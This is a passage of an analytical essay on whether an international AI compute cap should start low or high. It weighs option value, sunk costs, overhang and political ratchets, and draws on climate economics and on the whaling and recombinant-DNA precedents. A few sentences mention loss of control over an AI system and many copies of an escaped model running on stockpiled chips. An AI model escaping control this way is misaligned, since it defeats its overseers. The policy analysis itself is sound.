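Gollier and colleagues then add irreversibility by ruling out negative consumption later, since negative consumption would remove past harm. If P is at least 2A, this constraint strengthens the case for consuming less in the first period. With γ = 0.5, expecting the same message cuts first-period consumption from 10 to less than 2. If P is less than 2A, irreversibility favours caution and the other effect favours consuming more, so first-period consumption may rise or fall.

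It is hard to say which case applies to governments. Gollier and colleagues report that estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, and that it would take a value of about 30 to explain why shares earn so much more than bonds. Most of that range is above 1, where learning alone would not justify precaution.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, think this makes the irreversibility effect look more fragile than it is. They argue that the condition on P and A is sufficient but not necessary for the effect, because it rests on Epstein's theorem, which gives only a sufficient condition. The two sides are partly answering different questions. Gollier and colleagues ask when better information of any kind is guaranteed to lower the first choice, and their condition is necessary for that guarantee. Even without the guarantee, learning may lower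 the first choice in a particular decision with a particular source of news.

Narain and colleagues also found, in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (2005), that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to exchange benefits now for benefits later. In the usual models with constant γ, that unwillingness is a high γ, so the two groups largely agree on this point. *Option Value and Flexibility* (Salanié and Treich, 2009) generalises Epstein's theorem and shows that the effect of learning has a definite direction only within a limited class of models. That class includes all the classical models, which may be why the early results looked so general.

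### Why climate models disagree

Climate economists have studied for decades whether to act now or wait to learn more, the same choice that negotiators of a cap would face. Their evidence comes from simulations, so it can show what follows from different assumptions but not which policy worked.

Gollier and colleagues report that William Nordhaus and, separately, Alan Manne and Richard Richels found in the early 1990s that the prospect of learning had little or no effect on how much to cut emissions now. Others used these results to support modest cuts. Gollier and colleagues suggest that the modellers' assumptions may explain the finding. Many climate models used logarithmic utility (γ = 1), for which learning has no effect, and left out any irreversibility constraint. This explanation would still have to be checked in a full climate model.

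In a working-paper version of their study, Ulph and Ulph added uncertainty, learning and irreversibility to an existing empirical model of warming. For most values of its parameters, the prospect of better information called for smaller cuts in emissions now. In Charles Kolstad's 1996 model, the cuts themselves were hard to undo. If governments cannot quickly scrap pollution-control equipment they have paid for, the prospect of learning favours cutting less at first. A low compute cap could also cause sunk losses, which would weaken the case for it in the same way.

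The irreversibility of warming had little effect in these models because governments would rarely want to reverse enough of it for the limit to matter. After bad news about the climate, they would want to cut emissions sharply, perhaps to zero, but Gollier and colleagues thought it rather unlikely that they would want negative emissions. Mäler suggests that scholars may have reached opposite conclusions because of differences in the cost of reversal and in whether the starting level is high or low.

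*Carbon prices for the next hundred years* (Gerlagh and Liski, 2018) adds that the answer can change over time. In its model, people learn about the impacts of warming from warming itself. The best carbon price grows faster than the economy while past warming has been too slight to reveal the long-run cost, and more slowly once warming starts to provide information. If AI is similar, a long record of harmless large models would justify relaxing a cap only if those models were large enough to have revealed the danger.

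One difference between AI and global warming favours a low initial cap. One year's extra emissions are a small part of the total, and governments can offset them by cutting emissions later, but no cut in later training can offset the publication of a dangerous model. Bad news about AI is therefore more likely to make governments wish they could undo their earlier choice.

### How the features of AI fit the conditions

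When training is safe up to a sharp threshold and catastrophic beyond it, choosing a cap is close to an all-or-nothing choice, even though the cap can take any value. In the following example, each tenfold step in compute below the one where danger begins brings a benefit of 1 in the first period and 4 later. Allowing the step where danger begins causes a permanent loss of 40, and neither that step nor any higher one brings any benefit. The parties care only about average outcomes, and the danger stays hidden during the first period.

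| Step allowed | Chance that danger begins in this step | Expected loss | Expected benefit, both periods | Expected benefit, first period only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 to 10^25 | 2% | 0.8 | 4.9 | 0.98 |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 4% | 1.6 | 4.7 | 0.94 |
| 10^26 to 10^27 | 8% | 3.2 | 4.3 | 0.86 |
| 10^27 to 10^28 | 16% | 6.4 | 3.5 | 0.70 |

Parties who will learn nothing should allow every step whose expected loss is smaller than its benefit over both periods, so they set the first cap at 10^27. Parties who are certain to learn the threshold before they choose again should compare the expected loss with only the first-period benefit, because if they wait and the step proves safe, they can still get the second-period benefit. They therefore set the first cap at 10^25.

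As in the two-cap example, the prospect of learning changes the choice only when the loss is moderate. If the loss is 1,000, the parties should stay at 10^24 whether or not they expect to learn, and if it is 4, they should allow all four steps either way.

Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, studied a similar threshold in lakes, where pollution beyond some unknown point does lasting damage. The prospect of learning more can strengthen the case for early control, but if the lake is already too damaged to recover, doing nothing can be better. By the same reasoning, a low AI compute cap would lose much of its value if the dangerous capability were already in circulation.

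The lasting spread of capabilities fits the conditions better for some kinds of harm than for others. If governments can neither recall a model nor limit what it does, the first cap acts as a floor and learning favours a lower one. If they can undo part of the harm at a cost, learning still favours a lower cap for parties who would start low, but it can favour a higher one for parties who would start high and expect to retreat.

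Nobody has established how governments weigh losses on this scale. The rule comparing P with 2A applies if harm grows with the amount of training allowed, for instance because each new capable model gives defenders more work. The rule matters much less if all the harm comes from crossing one threshold, because the initial cap then affects the later period mainly through whether the parties have already crossed it. Security researchers' experience with software flaws in 2026 looks more like harm that grows with training, while loss of control over an AI system would be harm from crossing a threshold.

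## What a low first cap can lose for good

In the two-period model, parties who start with a low cap lose only the first-period benefit b1, because they can still collect the later benefits once they raise the cap. But a low start may also destroy things that raising the cap cannot restore, in which case the model understates the loss.

### Sunk costs pull the other way

Pollution controls pose the same problem, since early cuts can prevent permanent damage but also waste money on equipment that nobody can resell. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied the trade-off between these two risks. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, explained that an analyst who works with averages can be misled in both directions. Ignoring permanent damage makes the policy look worse than it is and ignoring its sunk costs makes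 it look better, so the net effect can go either way.

In a numerical example from Pindyck's *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001), a policy that ends a source of pollution has an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion. Each ton of the pollutant does $20 of damage a year now, and in ten years that figure will change to either $10 or $30, with equal chances. On average the policy prevents $2.5 billion of damage, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But waiting ten years, and then adopting it only if the damage turns out to be high, is worth $87 million more than adopting it now.

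Small changes in the assumptions reverse that answer. If the pollutant decays at 1% a year instead of 2%, acting now is better by $0.162 billion. Acting now is also better, by $0.098 billion, if the government can recover 90% of the cost by cancelling the policy later. So it matters a great deal whether the costs of a restriction can be recovered, and not only how large they are.

Starting with a high cap corresponds to waiting in Pindyck's pollution example. The comparison is limited because ten more years of pollution do about $0.8 billion of damage there, whereas ten years of AI training in a dangerous range might do all the damage possible.

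Other economists disagree about which effect is usually larger. Sims writes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that sunk costs and political inflexibility often outweigh irreversible environmental damage. Narain and Fisher (1999) found roughly the opposite in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming*, using a model where people cannot act on new information. In Pindyck's models, more uncertainty always means more delay, but Saphores and Carr found that large enough uncertainty about the environment calls for immediate cuts. The pollution literature therefore gives negotiators no general answer.

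### Adding a permanent loss to the model

Let C be the average loss that a low start causes and that raising the cap later cannot repair. It excludes b1, which the model already counts. Starting low is then better if

qpD > (1 − p)b1 + C

In the base example, the left side is 5 and (1 − p)b1 is 4.5, so starting low is better only if C is below 0.5. The total benefit of a safe range is 25, so a permanent loss of more than a fiftieth of that makes starting high better.

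This condition assumes that parties who learn nothing would raise the cap anyway. When D is larger, they would keep it low, and the largest allowable C is the difference between the two values calculated earlier. The last column of the table uses the earlier case of partly reversible harm, in which the parties have a 0.8 chance of discovering the danger under a high cap and can then prevent 40% of the harm.

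| Loss if dangerous (D) | Start low | Start high, harm permanent | Room for C | Room for C if a cut prevents 40% of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 12.5 | 0.5 | none |
| 200 | 9 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 9 | −77.5 | 86.5 | 54.5 |

Someone who expects a loss of 1,000 can accept very large permanent costs. For someone who expects a loss of 100 or 200, the choice may depend on C, so each possible loss needs to be checked separately.

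Fisher and Hanemann's test is whether a change is economically irreversible, meaning that nobody expects undoing it ever to be worthwhile, even if it is physically possible. Their example is a polluting steel mill that its owners could convert into a bowling alley. A lost lead or an empty data centre may also be physically reversible but economically irreversible.

### Lives and benefits lost to delay

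The most serious candidate for C is the people who die while the cap is low. If advanced AI would have cured their diseases, their deaths are a loss that raising the cap later cannot reverse.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues for speed, comparing developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He takes a person-affecting stance, counting only what happens to people who already exist, and concludes that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In his simplest model, launching superintelligence raises average life expectancy even if the chance of catastrophe is as high as 97%.

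The 97% figure depends on how long people would live if all went well. Someone with 40 years left gains life expectancy by accepting a 97% risk of immediate death only if surviving would give them more than about 1,300 years. Bostrom's more complicated models allow for the possibility that extra years are worth less to people who already have many, and for a preference for helping the worst off.

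In the two-period model, Bostrom's stance changes D more than C. The base example assumes that the loss from catastrophe is four times what a safe range could bring. If only existing people count and success would give them a thousand years each, catastrophe would take a few decades from each of them, and the benefit would be many times larger. D then falls far below 45, the level below which the parties should start high even if they are certain to learn the truth.

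His conclusion allows for some pauses. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the best plan for many settings is to move quickly to the capability and then pause briefly before full deployment. A high cap followed by a halt would come close to this. But the plan requires developers to hold a very capable system safely during the pause, and the break-in at Hugging Face gives reason to doubt that they can.

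Bostrom also limits his own claim. In the opening note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he set aside a planned analysis of how to minimise extinction risk. In the LessWrong discussion, he added that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, a critic aged 58 calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances and says AI might kill him before he is 65. Even people who care only about those now alive can therefore reject Bostrom's conclusion if they think the danger is near and delay would reduce it.

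For a rough upper limit on this part of C, suppose the benefits in the later period go only to people alive today, in equal shares, and that anyone who dies before then loses their share. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of those alive. In the base example the later benefits average 18. A three-year first period would reduce them by 2.2%, or 0.4, so starting low is still barely better. A five-year first period would reduce them by 3.7%, or 0.66, so the parties should start high.

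The true figure is probably lower. The calculation assumes that models between the two caps would immediately prevent every death, but new treatments also need trials and factories. Researchers could also keep using existing models on medical problems, and MIRI's draft allows exceptions for medical technology. A better estimate would measure how much faster medicine advances with models above the low cap than with models below it.

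Matthew Barnett similarly argues that pausing AI would gravely harm billions of living people by delaying medical progress. One reply, the option-value argument, is that raising the chance of an excellent future by two percentage points, through learning and preparing first, is worth far more than reaching that future ten years sooner.

Two per cent of the future is worth more than ten years only if that future lasts longer than 500 years. Someone who counts later generations will easily accept a future that long, but someone who counts only living people will accept it only if AI greatly extends their lives, and the oldest of them may not survive the delay.

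Barnett answers that the option-value argument would justify delaying every large change, and that in the past it might have held back the industrial revolution. This objection is fair against anyone who treats irreversibility alone as a reason to wait. In the two-period model, a delay has no value unless people learn or prepare during it, and it is hard to say how people in the eighteenth century could have used the extra time. A defender of a low cap has to show that AI is different because a delay would offer a reasonable chance of learning and the possible loss is far larger than any risked with steam engines.

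Economists who count the whole human future reach very different answers from Bostrom's. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) find that a planner acting for humankind would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction. If the planner could not reduce that risk to zero, it might be best to forgo AI that can do all human work. The result reverses only if people's satisfaction can grow without limit as they get richer. The main disagreement is therefore about whose future counts and how much extra wealth is worth. A longer first period of research would not settle either question.

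### A lead lost to rivals outside the agreement

A cap slows only the companies that comply with it. Suppose a US cap halted progress at the leading American companies for a year, while a foreign rival that started eight months behind continued at its old pace. The rival would end the year four months ahead. Eight months is the upper end of the earlier estimates of how far open-weight models lag, and several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

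The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* uses the same comparison in the opposite way, suggesting that the United States could slow down alone if its lead grew large enough. An international cap that included China would remove the main rival, leaving other states and hidden projects as the worry.

Whether anyone could regain a lost lead depends on how AI progresses. *Cruxes for overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, compares two simple pictures. In the first, after a pause, a laboratory quickly catches up to where it would have been, so it loses its lead only temporarily. In the second, it resumes at its old rate of progress and stays behind by the length of the pause. AI Impacts thinks the truth lies somewhere in between.

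AI that does AI research could make the loss much worse. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* summarises the philosopher's argument that a laboratory a year behind stays about a year behind while progress is steady. Once AI systems start improving themselves, the first laboratory to reach that point could gain many years' worth of progress on the rest. In that case, a laboratory that lost its lead at the wrong moment would never regain it. Gan's one-year limit on delaying any capability is meant to keep this risk small.

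A hidden project could also gain more from cheating under a low cap. At full speed, 1,000 H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP in about four months, in a building that might look like a hospital in satellite images. If the cap were 10^24 FLOP, the resulting model could be the strongest trained since the treaty began, whereas a cap of 10^27 would let other developers legally use a hundred times as much compute. But MIRI's draft would let existing models stay in use, so the hidden model would have to outperform those too to give its owners a decisive advantage.

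Outsiders also reduce the protection that the low cap provides. Let s be the chance that someone outside the agreement trains in the forbidden range during the first period and, if it is dangerous, causes the full loss. Learning can then prevent harm only when no outsider has already caused it, and the condition becomes

(1 − s)qpD > (1 − p)b1 + C

With the base numbers and C at zero, the low start is better only if s is below 0.1. If D is 200, it is better for s up to 0.55. So a low cap that covers only some of the capable states is hard to justify for anyone whose numbers are near the base example, even before they count the lost lead as part of C.

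If the lead were worth 10 units, the chance of losing it permanently would have to be below 5% for C to stay under 0.5. Nobody has measured that chance. The most useful evidence would be how far behind the strongest outsider is, how many advanced chips it owns, and whether laboratories that pause catch up.

### Data centres left idle

Companies have already built data centres for training runs that a low cap would forbid. The money is spent whatever the parties decide, but the cap could reduce what the buildings and chips are still worth. Chips also lose value each year as better ones appear, so a year in which they stand idle cannot be made up later.

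Most chips that a low cap kept out of larger training runs would probably be used to serve customers or run experiments below the cap. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* puts final training runs at about 10% of the compute that companies devote to research and development, though this is one estimate for one laboratory in a single year. Buildings and power lines last much longer than chips and would still be useful once the cap rose.

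For most data centres, a low cap is costly, but the loss is largely recoverable. Income missed during the first period belongs in b1, and including it in C as well would count it twice. Only the value still missing after the parties raise the cap belongs in C. The rental price of AI chips in the months after a cap took effect would show its size fairly directly.

Pindyck adds that when companies know a policy may be reversed, they postpone investments that a reversal would waste, so more of the policy's cost can be recovered. Developers who expected the cap to rise might build sites that could serve customers now and train large models later. Developers who believed it would never rise would build less, and if it did rise, new capacity would take years to arrive.

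### Monitoring powers that outlast their purpose

Enforcing a low cap requires more intrusive inspection than enforcing a high one. AI Impacts observes that authorities could monitor runs above 10^26 FLOP much more easily than runs above 10^20. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would approve runs from 10^22 FLOP upwards and governments would interview AI researchers. A treaty that capped training at 10^27 FLOP could focus on far fewer large sites.

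The loss is fully reversible in law, because governments can repeal such powers. In practice, officials may keep a register of chips or a right to question scientists because they find other uses for it. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* describes a related worry that a government with the authority to slow AI down would use it even when another tool would work better. By Fisher and Hanemann's test, the power is irreversible if nobody who could give it up would ever gain by doing so.

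No one appears to have estimated this loss for AI. The history of other inspection regimes and emergency laws could show how often such powers remain after the reasons for them have gone. Only the extra powers that a low cap needs count towards C, since a high cap would need inspectors too.

Making the powers temporary might reduce the loss. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, a climate study, suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it can leave more flexibility. Inspection rights that lapsed unless the parties renewed them would have the same advantage, but a government that wanted to cheat could wait for them to expire.

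### How an overhang builds up

A low cap could also make later progress more dangerous. While it holds, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods, so developers build up an unused ability to train larger models, called an overhang. If the cap then disappears, they can train a much larger model at once instead of in steps that they could test.

AI Impacts gives two conditions for a jump. First, governments must suddenly reverse the policy or developers must evade it. Second, progress must be able to catch up with roughly where it would have been without the policy. A stable cap that nobody can evade produces no jump, however many chips accumulate. But a cap can end abruptly if it expires, a court strikes it down, or a rival's success frightens a government into repealing it.

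The size of the jump depends on how fast computing power grows. Suppose the largest run today uses 10^27 FLOP and the compute available for a single run keeps doubling every six months, the recent rate for frontier training. Suppose also, for illustration, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year.

| Years the cap has held | Largest run possible if it ends | Compute needed to match that run with today's methods |
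|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| 1 | 4 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^28 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 1.4 × 10^29 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^28 | 1.7 × 10^30 |

If the treaty collapsed after three years, a developer could make a single run 64 times the size of today's largest. Without a cap, developers would have reached that scale at about the same time, but through six doublings, with a chance to notice trouble after each.

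The real jump would probably be smaller. AI Impacts points out that a 10^28 FLOP run goes better for a team that did a 10^27 run the year before. Laboratories that had been under a cap would also have weaker AI tools for research, less income and less ability to attract staff. If they could use only three of the six doublings, the jump would be eightfold. Better methods might also arrive more slowly, because researchers discover some of them only by training large models.

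A cap of 10^27 FLOP would create the same 64-fold overhang if kept for three years, since it would stop the largest runs from growing just as a cap of 10^24 would. The overhang is therefore an argument against leaving any cap fixed for a long time. A low cap also adds the range from 10^24 to 10^27, which developers had already explored with older methods. Three years of better methods would make a new run of 10^27 FLOP as capable as one of 2.7 × 10^28 today. Parties that wanted to raise the cap only to the capability of today's largest models would have to stop at about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

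A sudden jump is worse than the same progress spread over years because preparation is most useful just before a dangerous capability appears, when researchers have similar models to experiment on. According to *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a six-month pause long before then may add no time to this period, and if the rebound falls within it, the pause leaves less time than no pause would have. The stock of chips also matters after training. A commenter on AI Impacts' page estimated that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 chips to train but could run on about eight, so a large stock could run many copies of an escaped model.

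In the two-period model, the overhang raises C by the chance that the cap ends suddenly, times the extra chance of catastrophe from the resulting jump, times D. When D is 100, a 10% chance of a sudden end and a five-percentage-point rise in the chance of catastrophe add 0.5, which is all the room C has to rise. When D is 1,000, the same chances add 5, and C has room to rise by 86.5. The overhang is reversible if the parties keep control of the cap, because they can release it slowly, but a catastrophe during the jump would be irreversible.

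### Raising the cap gradually, and limiting chips

A rising cap releases part of the overhang gradually. If a cap that starts at today's frontier doubles every year while available compute grows fourfold, the overhang after three years is a factor of 8, compared with 64 under a fixed cap. Developers also keep training larger models, so they retain the experience that a freeze would erode.

A cap that starts at 10^24 has much further to climb, because the compute available for one run is already a thousand times larger. If the parties raised the cap tenfold every year, the gap would narrow to a factor of 64 after three years and close after about seven and a half, because available compute would keep growing too. The parties would never raise the cap more than tenfold at once, but for most of that time its sudden collapse could still allow a large jump in the compute used for one run.

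The overhang also makes cheating easier. On the assumptions in the table, after three years, matching today's largest models would take only 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which 10,000 H100s could perform in about six weeks at full speed. A facility with that many chips is roughly the smallest that satellites can reliably spot. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that more developers could exceed the ceiling as doing so became cheaper, and that each would gain more by breaking it.

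Limits on chips address the cause of hardware overhang, which is growth in available compute. If governments slowed that growth to one doubling a year, the hardware overhang after three years would be a factor of 8 even under a fixed cap, and a cap that doubled yearly would add none. Algorithms would still improve. The losses would be large, because the same chips run medical software, search engines and ordinary AI services. A state that stopped building chip factories would also need years to restart, so a chip limit could create one irreversible loss while reducing another.

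A long cap may by itself slow chip progress. Makers improve chips partly by producing them in quantity, and several years of weaker demand could mean fewer chips are made. A six-month pause would be too short to have this effect. Even under a long cap, demand might not weaken much, because the AI industry is already short of chips and companies could use them to serve customers. Those chips would still be part of the overhang, because their owners could switch them to training on the day the cap ended.

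## Whether raising a cap is easier than lowering it

In the two-period model so far, the parties adjust the cap according to the evidence. Real governments also face pressure from companies, voters and rivals, which may make a cap easier to move in one direction than the other (a political ratchet). There are plausible arguments that a compute cap would ratchet upward, and others that it would ratchet downward.

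### Pressure for a higher cap

Suppose a treaty caps training at 10^24 FLOP and one member proposes raising the cap to 10^25. A few companies could earn billions, while everyone else would bear a small share of the added risk. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that voters with scattered interests rarely organise well enough to beat a concentrated industry. George Stigler went further in 1971, concluding that industries generally gain control of their own regulation and use it to their benefit. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the law professor Gregory Dickinson applies both arguments to technology and expects the largest firms to shape the rules meant to restrain them.

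Money that companies have already spent adds to the pressure. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Matthew Barnett who opposes a pause) lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. One is society's growing dependence on AI, which he thinks would be difficult to reverse. This includes large investments, such as new data centres, that assume models will keep improving. He classes the political influence of AI companies as reversible, though he expects them to lobby against restraint and perhaps to use their own models to sway public opinion.

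Rivalry between states also creates pressure to raise the cap. A government that suspects another of cheating, or of preparing to leave the treaty, will want a higher cap so that its own companies do not fall behind. Peter Barnett adds that a war between the United States and China would make even basic talks on AI infeasible and push both sides to build stronger systems.

All these pressures would also make a high cap hard to lower. Companies may resist a cut even more than a refusal to raise the cap, because they would lose something they already use.

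### Pressure to keep the cap where it is

Restrictions can also outlast the reasons for them. Dickinson describes what American lawyers call ossification, in which the procedures for changing a rule become so burdensome that agencies stop updating it. A treaty body would follow different procedures, but its powerful members would have to agree to each change.

Officials also face more blame for wrongly raising a cap than for wrongly refusing to raise it. If they approve an increase and a disaster follows, everyone knows who approved it, but if they refuse an increase that would have been safe, nobody can identify the patients a better model would have helped.

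Some companies might prefer a low cap. Under MIRI's draft, the owners of existing models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP would face no newly trained competitors while the cap stayed low. Most governments have no frontier developer in their country, so raising the cap would bring their companies little benefit and expose their citizens to the same risk as everyone else.

Since both arguments are plausible, it helps to look at how comparable limits have moved and whether evidence moved them.

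### Whales

In 1982 the members of the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set catch limits for commercial whaling at zero from the 1985/86 season. The Commission promised in its *Amendments to the Schedule* to keep the limit "under review, based upon the best scientific advice" and to assess its effects by 1990. According to the Commission's *The 'moratorium'*, this wording implied that better science might later allow limits above zero for some stocks.

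The Commission's scientists reviewed the stocks and designed a cautious procedure for calculating safe catches, which the Commission accepted in 1994. But it has never used the procedure to set a commercial quota.

Members kept adding conditions before commercial whaling could resume. At the 1992 meeting, 16 of the 28 countries present voted to set up a monitoring scheme as the framework for any quotas. Eleven abstained, and only Norway, which wanted to end the moratorium at once, voted against (Los Angeles Times, 1992). In 1999 members again declined to let Japanese coastal communities take 50 minke whales (the Commission's report for 1999–2000). A compromise plan failed in 2010. According to the International Whaling Commission (2010), catch limits and international trade were the hardest points to settle. In 2018 members voted 41 to 27 against a Japanese proposal to resume commercial whaling,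 and Japan left the Commission the following year.

Evidence was not enough to lift the limit because the dispute was partly about whether whaling is acceptable. The Commission lists differing attitudes on that question among the reasons for its original decision, and a count of minke whales would not persuade someone who thinks killing them is wrong. The voting rule also made the limit hard to raise, because setting a catch limit takes three-quarters of the votes cast. Nine of the 32 countries that voted for or against in 1982 could therefore have blocked any later increase.

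The low limit on whaling also drove members away. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 under a formal objection, and the whaling nations of the North Atlantic founded their own organization.

But in the early 1960s, when whaling nations dominated it, the same Commission erred in the other direction. It set the Antarctic limit so high that the fleets could not catch enough whales to reach it, and members resisted the cuts that scientists recommended. Whether the limit was easier to raise or to lower depended on which countries held the votes.

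### Recombinant DNA

Rules on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by splicing genes from one organism into another, changed as evidence accumulated. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments because nobody knew whether a bacterium carrying foreign genes could start an epidemic. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, issued guidelines that banned some experiments and allowed others only in special laboratories.

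Later evidence was mostly reassuring. In 1977 a group of specialists concluded that the weakened strain of *E. coli* used in laboratories was very unlikely to become able to cause an epidemic. NIH researchers then put the DNA of a mouse virus into such bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH relaxed the rules in late 1978 and again several times by 1982.

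Scientists and young biotechnology companies also lobbied for looser rules, and American laboratories worried about competition from Europe. Because the evidence also supported looser rules, nobody can say how much the lobbying and the evidence each contributed. The case also can't show what would have happened after bad news, because there was very little.

Two features made this success easier than it would be for AI. One agency controlled the guidelines and could revise them without a treaty or a new law. Congress considered several bills on the subject but passed none. Researchers could also test the main fear cheaply, in a sealed laboratory, while the restrictions were in force. Learning under a low AI cap would be harder, because researchers have no experiment that answers the question about larger models so directly.

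### The European carbon market

The European Union's carbon market began in 2005 with a cap that was too high. Companies in the market need an allowance for every ton of carbon dioxide they emit. Governments had set the number of allowances largely from companies' forecasts, because no verified emissions figures existed. The first verified figures appeared in April 2006 and showed that companies had emitted about 4% less than they had allowances for. The price of an allowance fell by more than half within weeks and was close to zero by late 2007.

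Governments had fixed the EU's carbon cap until the end of 2007, so a tighter one took effect only in January 2008, about twenty months after emissions data showed that the first was too high. Then the recession cut factory output, which left the new cap too high as well. By 2013 companies held about two billion unused allowances, roughly a year's emissions. In April of that year the European Parliament rejected a plan to postpone some auctions of new allowances, then accepted it in July. A reserve that takes surplus allowances off the market began operating in 2019, about a decade after the recession.

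The carbon market's cap was eventually lowered in response to the evidence, and governments have since tightened it further. Cutting emissions slowly still did some good, but a slow cut to an AI compute cap could come too late. The fastest correction in the carbon market took twenty months, while open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months.

### Limits on AI since 2023

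Governments have not yet adopted a training cap, so the nearest cases are weaker limits. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Republican platform had promised. Three days later he signed another order that committed the government to American dominance in AI. The reporting requirement ended because a different party won an election, without any new finding about the safety of large models.

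In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A model is equally dangerous whoever is ahead, so a condition based on Anthropic's lead shows that the loosening came from rivalry. This is imperfect evidence about a treaty, because a cap that bound every competitor at once would remove much of Anthropic's reason for dropping the pledge.

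Several American states moved the other way. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a safety bill for large models, partly because he wanted rules based on empirical evidence. He asked a group of experts for a report, which appeared in June 2025. In September he signed a milder law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law in December, after negotiations brought it closer to California's. It takes effect in January 2027. Also in December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

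California's law is probably the closest example of a limit that was tightened in response to evidence, since the expert report shaped it. But both laws require disclosure, and neither stops anyone from training a model. The veto suggests that a rule costing companies more would have met more resistance.

Two of the three AI limits loosened for reasons unrelated to danger, and each change required only one government or company to decide. This record is short, and it comes from institutions that are much simpler to change than a treaty. It does not support the assumption that bad news alone will stop a cap from rising.

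### The ratchet in the two-period model

Two more quantities describe what happens to a low cap after the parties learn the truth:

- u is the chance that they raise it after good news.
- s is the chance that they raise it despite bad news.

The model so far has assumed that u is 1 and s is 0. With the base numbers, raising the cap after good news is worth 18 on average (a 0.9 chance of gaining 20), and raising it despite bad news costs 10 (a 0.1 chance of losing 100). If the parties have an even chance of learning, and would raise the cap anyway if they learned nothing, starting low is worth

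0.5(18u − 10s) + 4

If the harm is permanent, starting high is worth 12.5. When the parties always act on good news, the low start is better only if s is below 0.1. When they never raise the cap despite bad news, it is better only if u is above 0.94. Small failures of both kinds can make the high start better. With u at 0.9 and s at 0.05, for example, the low start is worth 11.85, which is less than 12.5.

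Being able to raise the cap easily helps the case for a low start only if increases follow the evidence. If the cap is always raised, whatever the evidence shows, then u and s are both 1 and the low start is worth 8, the same as if nobody had learned anything.

The demands on politics relax as the possible loss grows.

| Loss if dangerous (D) | Value of starting low | Start high, harm permanent | If u = 1, start low when s is below | If s = 0, start low when u is above |
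|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 + 9u − 5s | 12.5 | 0.1 | 0.94 |
| 200 | 9u − 10s | 2.5 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 9u − 50s | −77.5 | any value | any value |

With a loss of 200, starting low is better even if the political process works poorly. With a loss of 1,000, starting low is always better than starting high. A low cap that can never be raised is worth zero, and once s is above 0.18, a low cap that can be revised is worth less than that. The parties would then do better to lock the low cap permanently. People who fear extinction therefore have a reason to want a rigid cap, even though they would lose the benefits of raising it after good news.

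Political failure can also reduce the value of a high start. Let c be the chance that the parties cut a high cap after discovering that it allows dangerous training. As in the earlier case of partly reversible harm, suppose they have a 0.8 chance of discovering this and a cut would prevent 40% of the harm. Starting high is then worth 12.5 + 3.2c. A low start with perfect politics is worth 13, so it is better only if c is below about 0.16. Anyone who accepts numbers close to the base ones and prefers a low start must therefore believe that governments would almost never make a justified cut, and that the same governments would almost never grant an unjustified rise.

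Those two beliefs are hard to hold together, because the lobbying that defeats a justified cut also helps to win an unjustified rise. Suppose bad news fails to stop a rise as often as it fails to bring about a cut, so that s = 1 − c, and good news always leads to a rise. If the loss is 100, the parties should start with a high cap whatever c is. If the loss is 200, they should start with a low one only if c is above 0.97.

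That is probably too harsh on the low start, because leaving a cap alone is usually politically easier than reducing it. If bad news fails to stop a rise only half as often as it fails to bring about a cut, the low start is better for every value of c when the loss is 200, but the high start is still better when the loss is 100. An upward ratchet therefore strengthens the case for a low start only for people who expect fairly large losses, and only if holding a cap is easier than cutting it.

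### How a fixed cap loosens by itself

Algorithmic progress can also weaken a cap without anyone voting to raise it. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as assumed for the overhang, then in two years a run of 10^24 FLOP will achieve what takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the equivalent is 36 × 10^24 FLOP.

OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b illustrates the effect. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that OpenAI trained it with about as much compute as GPT-3 used in 2020, and that it does substantially better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch infers progress of two to five times a year from this family of models.

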